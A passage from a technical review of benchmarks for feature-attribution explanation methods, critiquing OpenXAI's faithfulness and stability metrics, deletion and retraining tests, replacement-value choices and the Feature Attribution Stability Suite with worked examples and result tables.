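The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME all have a PGI of 0.076 for the logistic regression on HELOC, the home-credit dataset. Gradient times input scores 0.046, SHAP 0.045 and random attributions 0.039. The formula above predicts the split between the first four methods and the next two. With OpenXAI's settings, the first four all estimate slopes.

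Judging by the scores of random attributions, these averages seem to cover only the top quarter of the features, as the agreement scores do. If they covered every K, random attributions should have nearly the same PGI and PGU, because a random top K is no different from any other random set of features. On HELOC, however, their PGU is 0.098, 2.5 times their PGI. Averaging over K = 1 to 6 would give a ratio of about 2.4 if all 23 coefficients were the same size. With K at most 6, PGU would always perturb at least 17 features, which may be why it separates the methods less clearly, with scores ranging only from 0.073 to 0.098.

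An explanation method can have a high PGI without agreeing closely with the model's coefficients. On the German Credit dataset, all six methods have a PGI of 0.026 for the logistic regression, compared with 0.011 for random attributions. Yet feature agreement with the coefficients is 0.172 for SHAP and 1.000 for the gradient.

The neural networks are a more informative test because no formula determines the result in advance. The table gives PGI for seven of the eight datasets.

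| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| HELOC | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Adult Income | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| COMPAS | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
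| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.047 |

SmoothGrad scores within 0.001 of the gradient on all of these. The methods that estimate slopes outscore both gradient times input and SHAP on six of the seven datasets. The exception is the synthetic data, where gradient times input scores higher than Integrated Gradients.

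The order is different on the eighth dataset, German Credit. SHAP scores 0.063 and gradient times input scores about the same, while the gradient and LIME score 0.056. The reason is not clear. German Credit has many categorical features, which expand into 60 columns, and the benchmark flips discrete values instead of adding noise to them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are the most faithful methods on average. The scores support only the narrower conclusion that these methods best identify the features the models are most sensitive to. They don't reliably rank the leading methods against each other, because the differences are usually smaller than the standard errors of 0.003 to 0.007. On Adult Income, SHAP does no better than random on PGI, but PGI does not test whether SHAP correctly divides the prediction among the features relative to a reference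 input.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting features can produce images unlike any in the training data. If the predicted probability falls when black squares cover part of a photograph, the model may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to the squares themselves.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate these explanations. The procedure removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on such images, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information.

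Retraining takes a lot of computation. ROAR trains five models for each method and each level of removal to allow for random variation, so comparing eight methods at five levels takes 200 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) limited this computation by running its ROAR experiment only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. With Integrated Gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

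Because ROAR scores come from retrained models, they indicate which features matter in the dataset more than which features the original model used, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out. Suppose a table has two identical columns and the model uses only the first. An attribution that ranks the first column highest is correct, but after that column is removed, the retrained model can use the second and lose no accuracy. The original ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are removed.

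Another flaw, noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that the retrained model can use the positions of the removed pixels as a cue. For instance, if an attribution highlights exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced Remove and Debias (ROAD), which reduces computation by testing the original model without retraining. ROAD also makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Across eight attribution methods, the rankings with and without retraining had a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. These correlations show close agreement, although 0.84 still allows several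 methods to change places.

ROAR and ROAD can agree and still share a fault. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both. The CIFAR-10 experiment had already produced a similar result. Two methods with smooth maps scored slightly higher than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

PGI largely avoids unfamiliar inputs by making only small changes. But noise can push a feature at the end of its range past that limit, and independent noise can create unlikely combinations of correlated features. Small noise also does not suit every data type. PGI fails on skeleton data, and on time series the effect of a perturbation can depend on the class. The main drawback of PGI is that it measures the model's behavior only near the input. If the slope at a feature's present value is close to zero, PGI cannot detect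 that removing the feature entirely would change the prediction a lot.

### Dependence on the replacement value

Deletion requires a choice of replacement value, and *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice can decide which method scores best. Its theoretical argument uses a linear model, in which replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The best deletion score therefore comes from removing the features with the largest wᵢxᵢ first. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which removes one feature at a time and records the fall in the output) and RISE (Petsiuk and colleagues' own explanation method) all give this order.

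Picard and colleagues then replace removal with uniform noise between 0 and 1, and state that the gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal. This second result is incorrect as stated, because the noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average. In the three-feature model, adding it to a raises the logit by an average of 1, adding it to b raises the logit by 0.5, and adding it to c lowers the logit by 0.25. A lower output gives a better Deletion score, so the best order would be c, b, a, the reverse of the gradient's. The gradient is best if the noise has a mean of zero and the measure counts changes in either direction, as PGI does. So Picard and colleagues are still right that, even for a linear model, the best method depends on how the evaluator alters the features.

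They also scored more than a dozen attribution methods on ResNet50, a large convolutional image model, using 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including random noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and images with some spatial frequencies removed. The deletion ranking changed greatly from one replacement to another, and deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer.

Insertion gave much more stable rankings on the ResNet50, but this stability was not a sign of quality. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image's internal representation in the network was from that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. They conclude that insertion mostly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar images.

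A good replacement value should remove information without making the image unfamiliar, but the existing values that removed more information also produced stranger images. The model often predicted some class with confidence even when the image was made up entirely of replacement values, so a black or grey image that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for the network.

Filling deleted regions with a generative model can make the image more realistic, but it may restore the evidence that was deleted. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When deletion removes the snow, the generative model puts snow back, so the predicted probability of a husky stays high and a correct attribution gets a poor score.

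Their remedy is to compute a separate replacement image for each model. They search for an image that makes every activation in the model's penultimate layer zero, so that the last layer receives no evidence for any class. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns appear:

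φ* = argmin ‖h(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}))‖²

Here h gives the activations of the penultimate layer, r contains the fixed frequency strengths, φ contains the phases, and F⁻¹ converts frequencies back into an image. The resulting replacement removed information more effectively than existing replacements and stayed closer to the training data.

That improves the two properties they set out to balance, but it does not prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. The search may also fail to find the best image. Because each model gets its own replacement, a change in the ranking between two architectures could come from the replacement as well as from the methods.

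Another proposed solution is symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. Its developers found that it made rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues tested it with more methods and with replacements that removed more information, and found that its rankings still depended on which replacement was used.

### Settings that favour a preferred method

An evaluator who knows about this sensitivity can exploit it. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings that would improve the result of a chosen method. They varied the number of pixels changed at each step, the type of perturbation (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blurring), and whether the attributions were normalised. All 18 combinations used options common in published work.

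The study compared Saliency (the gradient), KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on four image datasets. LRP passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. The table gives the results for PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable because the settings change the scale.

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
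|---|---|---|---|
| Common default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method can rank first, depending on the settings. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, switching from uniform noise to blurring was enough to move LRP from last place to first. The search was less successful on ImageNet, where Saliency stayed first under all the chosen settings, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45. The experiment shows that rankings can be manipulated, but not that anyone has done so in published comparisons.

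Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41 (lower is better). Standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so LRP's lead over KernelSHAP means little. Average ranks can also differ sharply from the ranks under a small selection of settings. On ImageNet, Saliency had the worst average rank even though it came first under the default settings and all three chosen ones.

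Averaging ranks across settings makes it harder to manipulate the result by picking one convenient setting. But it takes much more computation, and the evaluator still has to decide which settings are reasonable and could favour one method by adding several similar settings that suit it. The average ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison.

OpenXAI publishes fixed settings, so a developer who uses them cannot tune the noise to suit a new method. The benchmark is still not neutral, because the choice of small noise favours methods that estimate slopes.

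### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

Another weakness of PGI is that it shrinks when the model is very confident. Suppose the three-feature model had an extra constant of 6 in its logit. The coefficients and their order would be the same, but the probability for the same input would be 0.9997. Noise on feature a would then move the probability by only 0.00004 instead of 0.014, which makes the prediction gap over 300 times smaller.

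When a benchmark averages over many predictions, the uncertain ones dominate the average because their prediction gaps are large. A method could therefore rank the features badly for every confident prediction with almost no effect on its score.

One solution is to measure the change in the logit. Noise on a, b and c would then give gaps of 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04 with or without the constant. But a large change in the logit may make no practical difference to someone whose predicted probability stays above 0.99. Another solution is to keep the probabilities but divide each gap by the gap from adding noise to every feature, so that confident and uncertain predictions count more equally.

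The same effect complicates OpenXAI's fairness results. Agarwal and colleagues compare the average PGU for men and women and treat a large difference as evidence of unfair explanations. On Adult Income with logistic regression, the differences are most notable for gradient times input and SHAP. If the model's probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 for one group, that group will have smaller prediction gaps under every method, and the absolute difference will tend to be largest for the methods with the highest PGU. Gradient times input and SHAP have about twice the PGU of the gradient method on this dataset, so at least part of the difference may come from the model's confidence.

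### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Some disagreements between measures would remain even if all these technical problems disappeared. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model of four on-off features. All four are on, and the model's score is 20. Turning off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions on three measures:

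- Infidelity is the average squared error when the attribution predicts the effect of each change. Here the changes turn off one feature at a time.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the top two features are turned off.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the top two features stay on.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
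|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution highest. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of changing any one feature, but it misses the interaction between the third and fourth features. Turning off either of these alone has little effect because the other largely compensates, but turning off both lowers the score by 19.

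Shanklin and colleagues argue that an attribution can be read as a prediction of how the output will change, a list of features the output depends on, or a list of features that are enough to produce it. Each reading needs its own test. They class PGI, like comprehensiveness, as a test of dependence, and PGU as a test of whether the remaining features can change without affecting the output. They say evaluators should justify their choice by what the explanation is for.

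Their main example is credit, the subject of several OpenXAI datasets. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official guidance gives two example methods, without requiring any particular one. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who only just passed. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo also compares the applicant with a reference, using Shapley values and an approved profile.

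For procedures that explain the distance between an applicant and a reference, replacing features with the reference values is a more natural test than adding small noise. PGI, which adds small noise, could give a low score to a notice that correctly identifies the largest contributions to that distance.

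## Stability of explanations under small input changes

Stability metrics change an input slightly, as PGI does, but measure the resulting change in the attribution instead of the change in the prediction. If two loan applicants differ by a few dollars of income and get the same decision, most people would expect nearly the same explanation for both.

### The three ratios

OpenXAI has three measures of stability: relative input stability (RIS), relative output stability (ROS) and relative representation stability (RRS). Each divides the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in something else. Let e be the list of scores for an input x, e′ the list for a slightly altered input x′, and ‖·‖ the length of a list treated as a vector (the square root of the sum of squares). In the 2024 revision of OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues use definitions equivalent to these:

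RIS = max [ (‖e − e′‖ / ‖e‖) ÷ (‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖) ]

ROS = max [ (‖e − e′‖ / ‖e‖) ÷ (‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) ]

RRS = max [ (‖e − e′‖ / ‖e‖) ÷ (‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ / ‖h(x)‖) ]

Here f(x) contains the predicted probabilities and h(x) contains the values in the network's first layer. Lower scores mean more stable explanations, so the measures quantify instability despite their names.

Each score is a maximum, so it measures the worst case among neighbours of x that have the same predicted class. OpenXAI requires the same class because explanations of an approval and a refusal should differ. Testing every neighbour is impossible, so OpenXAI samples 1,000 with a noise level of 10⁻⁵, keeps 100 that share the original prediction, and reports the largest ratio among them.

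A sample of 100 random input changes can miss the worst case, especially when there are many features. If an attribution responds to changes in only one direction, as the gradient does in logistic regression, the best-aligned of the 100 typically reaches about a third of the true maximum with 60 features, but less than 1% with the 150,528 values of a standard colour image. The same formula can therefore make explanations look more stable for images than for tabular data.

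Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced the three ratios in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They objected to an older measure, which compared the change in the attribution only with the change in the input, because a model can process two nearby inputs differently even when it assigns both to the same class. A small network trained on artificial data assigned some nearby inputs to the same class, although its internal values for them resembled those for the other class. An attribution should change in such cases, and RRS and ROS are meant to allow for this change.

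The three-feature model from the earlier sections shows what RIS detects. The gradient of its probability p is p(1 − p) times the coefficients 2, 1 and −0.5. A small change in the input alters p, which multiplies all three scores by the same factor. For any logistic regression with coefficients w, the gradient's RIS for very small changes is at most

‖x‖ · ‖w‖ · |1 − 2p|

For the input (0.1, 3, 2), this is 3.61 × 2.29 × 0.80 = 6.6. But the order and signs of the scores never change, and the gradient of the logit would not change at all. Unlike PGI and OpenXAI's agreement measures, RIS depends on the size of the scores. So a gradient can be somewhat unstable by RIS even when it agrees perfectly with the coefficients.

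### Two versions of the formulas

*Rethinking Stability* and the 2022 version of OpenXAI calculated relative changes feature by feature:

RIS = max [ ‖(e − e′)/e‖ ÷ max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε) ]

The divisions inside the bars apply to each feature separately, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The 2024 revision divides the lengths of whole vectors instead. Its formulas have no ε, although its text still describes one. The documentation for Quantus, a software library of evaluation measures, gives the feature-by-feature version with an ε of 10⁻⁶.

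The two versions can give different ratios for the same attributions. For the three-feature model's logit, gradient times input gives attributions of 0.2, 3 and −1. If a rises from 0.10 to 0.11, its attribution rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Both change by 10%, so the feature-by-feature ratio is 1. With whole vectors, the attribution changes by 0.63% and the input by 0.28%, so the ratio is 2.3.

The gap can be much larger for features with scores close to zero. If one score rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while the others stay at 3 and −1, the feature-by-feature change is 100% but the whole-vector change is 0.03%. When a feature's value is exactly zero, as in many yes-or-no columns, its percentage change is undefined.

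ROS originally used the absolute change in the logits, while OpenXAI uses the relative change in the probabilities. DIDSR's *Source code for evaluator.consistency.RIS*, an implementation for images, rotates the picture by default instead of adding noise. RIS scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues also derived a link between RIS and RRS. If the first layer never changes by more than L times the change in the input, then

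RIS ≤ L · (‖x‖ / ‖h(x)‖) · RRS

Their final formula has the ratio of lengths upside down, but the preceding line of the proof leads to the version above. The derivation works for whole vectors but not, in general, for the feature-by-feature version they used.

### OpenXAI's results

OpenXAI reports the logarithms of the scores. These appear to be natural logarithms, judging by the random control, so a difference of 1 means the scores differ by a factor of about 2.7, and a difference of 7 means a factor of about 1,100. The table gives log RIS for logistic regression on four of the eight datasets.

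| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Gradient times input | LIME | SHAP | SmoothGrad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.17 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 9.69 | 11.58 |
| German Credit | −0.78 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 9.59 | 10.01 | 8.87 | 12.84 |
| COMPAS | 1.49 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 10.64 | 10.02 | 11.39 | 13.11 |
| Framingham | 0.43 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 8.95 | 9.64 | 8.59 | 11.76 |

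In their discussion of logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues report average log RIS scores of 1.95 for Integrated Gradients, 3.16 for the gradient, 3.37 for gradient times input, and roughly 10 to 15 for LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and random attributions. These averages appear to include the neural networks too, because the gradient's 16 published scores, eight for each type of model, average 3.16, while its eight logistic regression scores average 1.79. The three leading methods rank in the same order either way.

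For neural networks, OpenXAI also reports RRS. These are the logarithms for the same four datasets:

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Gradient times input | LIME | SHAP | SmoothGrad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.51 | 4.23 | 4.13 | 20.60 | 9.74 | 30.62 | 10.80 |
| German Credit | 1.98 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 11.73 | 11.77 | 11.47 | 12.77 |
| COMPAS | 2.83 | 3.96 | 4.30 | 15.13 | 10.39 | 17.21 | 12.88 |
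| Framingham | 3.23 | 4.19 | 4.21 | 26.52 | 16.41 | 25.94 | 11.25 |

Integrated Gradients has the best RRS on all eight datasets. It has the best ROS on only four, and some of the differences are small compared with their standard errors. SmoothGrad has a worse RRS than random attributions on four datasets, and LIME does on three, even though both methods score close to the top on PGI.

### Random error in methods that sample

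The methods with high scores all use random sampling, and the three with low scores do not. A method that samples gives slightly different explanations each time it runs, even on the same input. This variation stays the same size as x′ approaches x, while the change in the input, which is in the denominator, shrinks towards zero.

Suppose one method's attribution always changes by twice the relative change in the input. A second method behaves the same way but also has a random error of 1%, which in the worst case adds to the real change.

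| Relative change in the input | RIS without random error | RIS with 1% random error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 12 |
| 0.001% | 2 | 1,002 |

OpenXAI's settings fit this explanation. LIME and SmoothGrad sample with a noise level of 0.1, which is 10,000 times the noise used to create the neighbours. Both methods should therefore sample from almost the same region around x as around x′, so most of the difference between the attributions for the two points must come from the samples drawn.

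OpenXAI fixes the seed of every method at 0, but the random draws must still differ between x and its neighbour x′, at least for the random control. Identical draws would give that control perfect stability, and its log RIS is between 11 and 14 on every dataset. If other methods did use identical draws for x and x′, the error could cancel and the explanation might not hold for them.

The random control's score is close to the value expected from the noise setting. Noise of 10⁻⁵ on 20 features moves the input by about 0.000045, while two independent random attributions typically differ by 1.4 times the length of either. If the input has a length of about 2, the relative change in the attribution is about 63,000 times the relative change in the input, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 11.1. The reported score on the synthetic data is 11.58, and taking the maximum over 100 neighbours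 would explain why it is slightly higher.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured random error by leaving the input unchanged. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. This gave each feature a distribution of scores, and they checked how much the distributions of adjacently ranked features overlapped. Their score for an attribution, k, is the number of top features whose distributions are clearly separate, so that their order is reliable.

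For a random forest model, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every input on two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs on the other two. On the first two datasets, SHAP gave practically identical scores in every run, which Conti and colleagues attribute to the large number of samples. Random error therefore depends partly on how much computation the user allows, and OpenXAI's result for SHAP is specific to its setting of 500 samples. For the seven features of COMPAS, an exact calculation with one reference input would take only 2⁷ = 128 model evaluations and have no random error.

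A user who runs LIME twice on the same input can get two different explanations. This random error matters, but it is separate from sensitivity to the input, and RIS measures the two together. Using the same random draws for x and x′ would isolate sensitivity, and running the method repeatedly on x would measure the random error.

The size of the noise can also change the ranking. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues set it at 0.05 and found SmoothGrad the most stable method on RRS and ROS, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average. Raising the noise from 10⁻⁵ to 0.05 would divide the part of RIS caused by random error by 5,000, lowering its logarithm by 8.5. SmoothGrad's score of 9.69 for logistic regression on the synthetic data would fall to about 1.2, compared with 2.49 for the gradient, although SmoothGrad's real response to the input would add to that. The earlier paper also used the feature-by-feature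 formulas, so the size of the noise may not be the only reason for the reversal.

SmoothGrad can do worse than random attributions, which random error alone doesn't explain. The likely cause is division by ‖e‖. When a network is very confident, its probabilities barely change around the input, so SmoothGrad's scores are close to zero. If a few of the samples for x′ land where the output is steeper, the new scores can be many times larger than the old ones. Random attributions avoid this problem because their length is rarely close to zero.

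The standard errors support the same conclusion. SmoothGrad's log RIS for the neural network on the synthetic data is 31.27, with a standard error of 1.00, and the standard errors for RRS and ROS are also 1.00. If each score is the logarithm of an average over 1,000 inputs, we would expect an error of 1.00 when a single input accounts for almost the whole average. The score would then depend very little on SmoothGrad's behaviour on the other 999 inputs, so a median would be a better summary.

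### Stable but uninformative attributions

A program that gives every feature a score of 1 for every input has an RIS, ROS and RRS of zero, the best possible value, whenever the denominators are not zero. However, its scores contain no information about the model.

OpenXAI's random control does not reveal that uninformative explanations can be stable, because it draws new attribution scores for every input. If it reused one random draw for all inputs, the attributions would be just as uninformative but perfectly stable. A stability benchmark needs both controls. Less extreme cases occur in practice, such as attention maps that are stable but highlight the wrong part of an image.

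The opposite problem arises when the model changes sharply. Suppose a loan model uses only income for applicants below a certain age and only savings for those above it. An applicant just below the threshold has an income of 0.8, savings of 0.8 and an age of 0.5, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising age by 0.002 takes the applicant across the threshold. The output stays at 0.8, but a faithful attribution switches from income to savings.

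The RIS for this change is about 870. A method that missed the threshold and always split the credit equally between income and savings would score 0. A method can therefore get a good stability score by leaving out something the model really does.

ROS doesn't help here because the output hasn't changed, so the formula divides by zero. RRS could help if the internal values differ on the two sides, but that depends on the layer. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues used the first hidden layer before its activation function, where each value is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Small changes in the input cause proportional changes there, so a switch later in the network doesn't affect the denominator. In OpenXAI, which also uses the first layer, log RIS and log RRS usually differ by less than 1.

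ROS divides by the change in the model's output, which is a problem even for smooth models when that change is tiny. In the three-feature model, raising a by 0.001 and lowering b by 0.002 changes their contributions by equal and opposite amounts, so the logit stays at 2.2. Gradient times input correctly changes from (0.2, 3, −1) to (0.202, 2.998, −1), but ROS is infinite because the change in the logit is zero.

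The feature changes in a random neighbour rarely cancel out exactly in the logit, but some come close. Among 100 neighbours of an input to a logistic regression, the smallest change in the logit is typically about 1% of the usual change. With 1,000 neighbours it would be about 0.1%, so drawing more neighbours can raise ROS even when the method and model stay the same.

This probably explains why, in OpenXAI's logistic regression results, the gradient and gradient times input have similar RIS scores but average log ROS scores of 1.04 and 3.56, respectively. The gradient's relative change is proportional to the change in the logit, so the numerator and denominator of ROS shrink together. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) adapted the three measures to skeleton data, and its ROS also divides by the change in the predicted probability, so it has the same weakness.

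### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Noise of 10⁻⁵ is far smaller than the variation between real photographs of the same object. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, introduced a benchmark for images with five larger changes:

- rotation by 15 degrees
- a horizontal shift of 20 pixels
- a 50% increase in brightness
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15
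- strong JPEG compression

The Suite's tests compared Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. They covered four image architectures and about 70,000 images from three datasets. The Suite compares attributions only if the model predicts the same class before and after the change to the image, and it reports the share of images that pass this filter.

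Three scores measure how similar the two attribution maps are. Structural similarity compares local patterns. Rank agreement is Spearman's correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means a random order. Top-100 overlap is the number of values in both top-100 lists divided by the number in at least one of them. Higher is better for all three scores. The table gives the results for ImageNet.

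| Method | Structural similarity | Rank agreement | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The methods ranked in the same order by average score on the other two datasets, CIFAR-10 and COCO. The choice of method affected scores more than the architecture did. Grad-CAM was about 0.2 ahead of Integrated Gradients, while the largest difference between architectures for a single method was 0.09.

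Separate scores are useful because they show how an attribution changed. Grad-CAM keeps nearly the same overall ranking, but fewer than a third of the values in the two top-100 lists appear in both. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse 7 × 7 maps absorb local disturbances. If so, part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its low resolution. They also acknowledge that a stable method can consistently highlight irrelevant features.

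Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say that LIME preserves the ranking comparatively well, but its rescaled rank agreement of 0.582 corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of only 0.16. The correlation is 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.93 for Grad-CAM.

Structural similarity can be high for unrelated maps if they are nearly flat. With the Suite's constants, two uncorrelated patches with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01 score 0.82. After rescaling, attribution maps with a few extreme values are almost flat everywhere else, which may be why Integrated Gradients does so much better on this score than on rank agreement. The Suite has no random control to measure how much of each score is due to such effects.

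The rotation results have a more basic problem, which is that the Suite compares the two maps pixel by pixel and its description includes no step that rotates the second map back. Rotation by 15 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 26 pixels, so a faithful map, which should follow the object, gets a lower score. This misalignment could explain why Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report a lower average for rotation and shifts (0.497) than for brightness and noise (0.557). They conclude from the difference that geometric changes make attributions less stable.

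The difference in stability between noise and rotation is also less consistent than Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) claims. In the paper's supplementary results for CIFAR-10, stability was lower under noise than under rotation in only 9 of the 16 combinations of method and architecture. Grad-CAM's lead is more consistent. It was the most stable method, and LIME the least, under both rotation and noise for every architecture and dataset.

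Only rotation and noise left many images to compare. On ImageNet, fewer than 0.1% of images kept their predicted class after the shift, the brightness change or the compression. These rates are surprisingly low for standard image classifiers, and the images may have been processed incorrectly. The paper also states that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, which conflicts with these rates because 0.1% of the 40,000 ImageNet images is only 40.

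The summary figures for this filter are unreliable too. The paper gives an average of 30.9% for rotation, but the 12 rates in the supplement average 49%. Counting the four ImageNet rates as zero gives the lower figure. For COCO, each network also had a new 80-class final layer that was apparently untrained, so the attributions on that dataset may explain arbitrary outputs.

All three of OpenXAI's stability formulas require the predicted class to stay the same, and the benchmark discards neighbours with a different prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar criticise earlier benchmarks, including OpenXAI, for measuring stability without this check, but they are wrong about OpenXAI. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues had already included the condition in March 2022. By default, Quantus returns no RIS value when the prediction changes.

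OpenXAI tests only small random changes and does not report how many neighbours pass the filter. Nearly all of them probably do when the noise is 10⁻⁵, but the share that passes matters for larger changes.

Requiring the predicted class to stay the same is a weak condition. A model's confidence can fall from 0.95 to 0.51 without changing the class, and a faithful attribution may then change a great deal. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest limiting the change in confidence as a future extension. ROS already partly accounts for such cases, because a large change in the probabilities increases its denominator.

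## The datasets, models and ranking rules that benchmarks choose

OpenXAI computes its faithfulness and stability scores on eight datasets and two kinds of model. Different datasets, models or rules for combining the scores could change the ranking.

### OpenXAI's datasets and models

Seven of the datasets contain real tabular data, and the eighth comes from SynthGauss, OpenXAI's data generator. The developers trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units on each dataset. The table lists each model's test accuracy and the number of features before categorical features expand into several columns.

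| Dataset | Features | What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | 64.00% | 61.50% |
| HELOC | 23 | Repayment of a home-equity credit line | 72.35% | 73.92% |
| Adult Income | 13 | Income above $50,000 | 83.25% | 84.62% |
| COMPAS | 7 | Risk of violent crime | 85.26% | 85.02% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | Financial distress within two years | 93.79% | 93.43% |
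| Pima Indians Diabetes | 8 | Diabetes | 69.48% | 77.92% |
| Framingham Heart Study | 15 | Heart disease | 80.19% | 80.87% |
| Synthetic | 20 | An artificial label | 81.76% | 90.32% |

The network is much more accurate than the logistic regression only on the synthetic and diabetes data. On the other six datasets, the two models are within 2.5 percentage points of each other, so the network may have learned a nearly linear function. Similar rankings for the two models are therefore weak evidence that rankings transfer between architectures.

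Both German Credit models are less accurate than a program that always predicts "good", which would be right for about 70% of the customers in that dataset. OpenXAI gives the two classes different weights in training, which can lower accuracy but help the models find more of the bad risks. Even so, a ranking of explanation methods made on these models may not hold for a model that a bank would use.

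Some of the test sets are also small. OpenXAI reports its results as averages over 1,000 test cases, but German Credit has only 1,000 records, and OpenXAI normally sets aside 20% for testing. The network's 61.50% accuracy on German Credit is consistent with 123 correct predictions out of 200. The diabetes dataset has 768 records, which leaves about 154 for testing.

OpenXAI's most important omission is tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost, which are widely used on tabular data. Their output changes in steps, so they have no useful gradients, and only two of OpenXAI's six methods, LIME and SHAP, could explain them. OpenXAI also has no regression or multiclass tasks. By default, the features in its synthetic dataset are uncorrelated within each cluster.

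### Versions and leaderboards

In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues described OpenXAI as having 22 measures and "the first ever public XAI leaderboards", and promised to add text and image datasets. The abstract of the 2024 revision gives 11 measures. This seems to be a change in counting, because the leaderboards on OpenXAI's website list 11 measures and a fairness version of each. The revision still covers only tabular data, with images and text planned for a later release.

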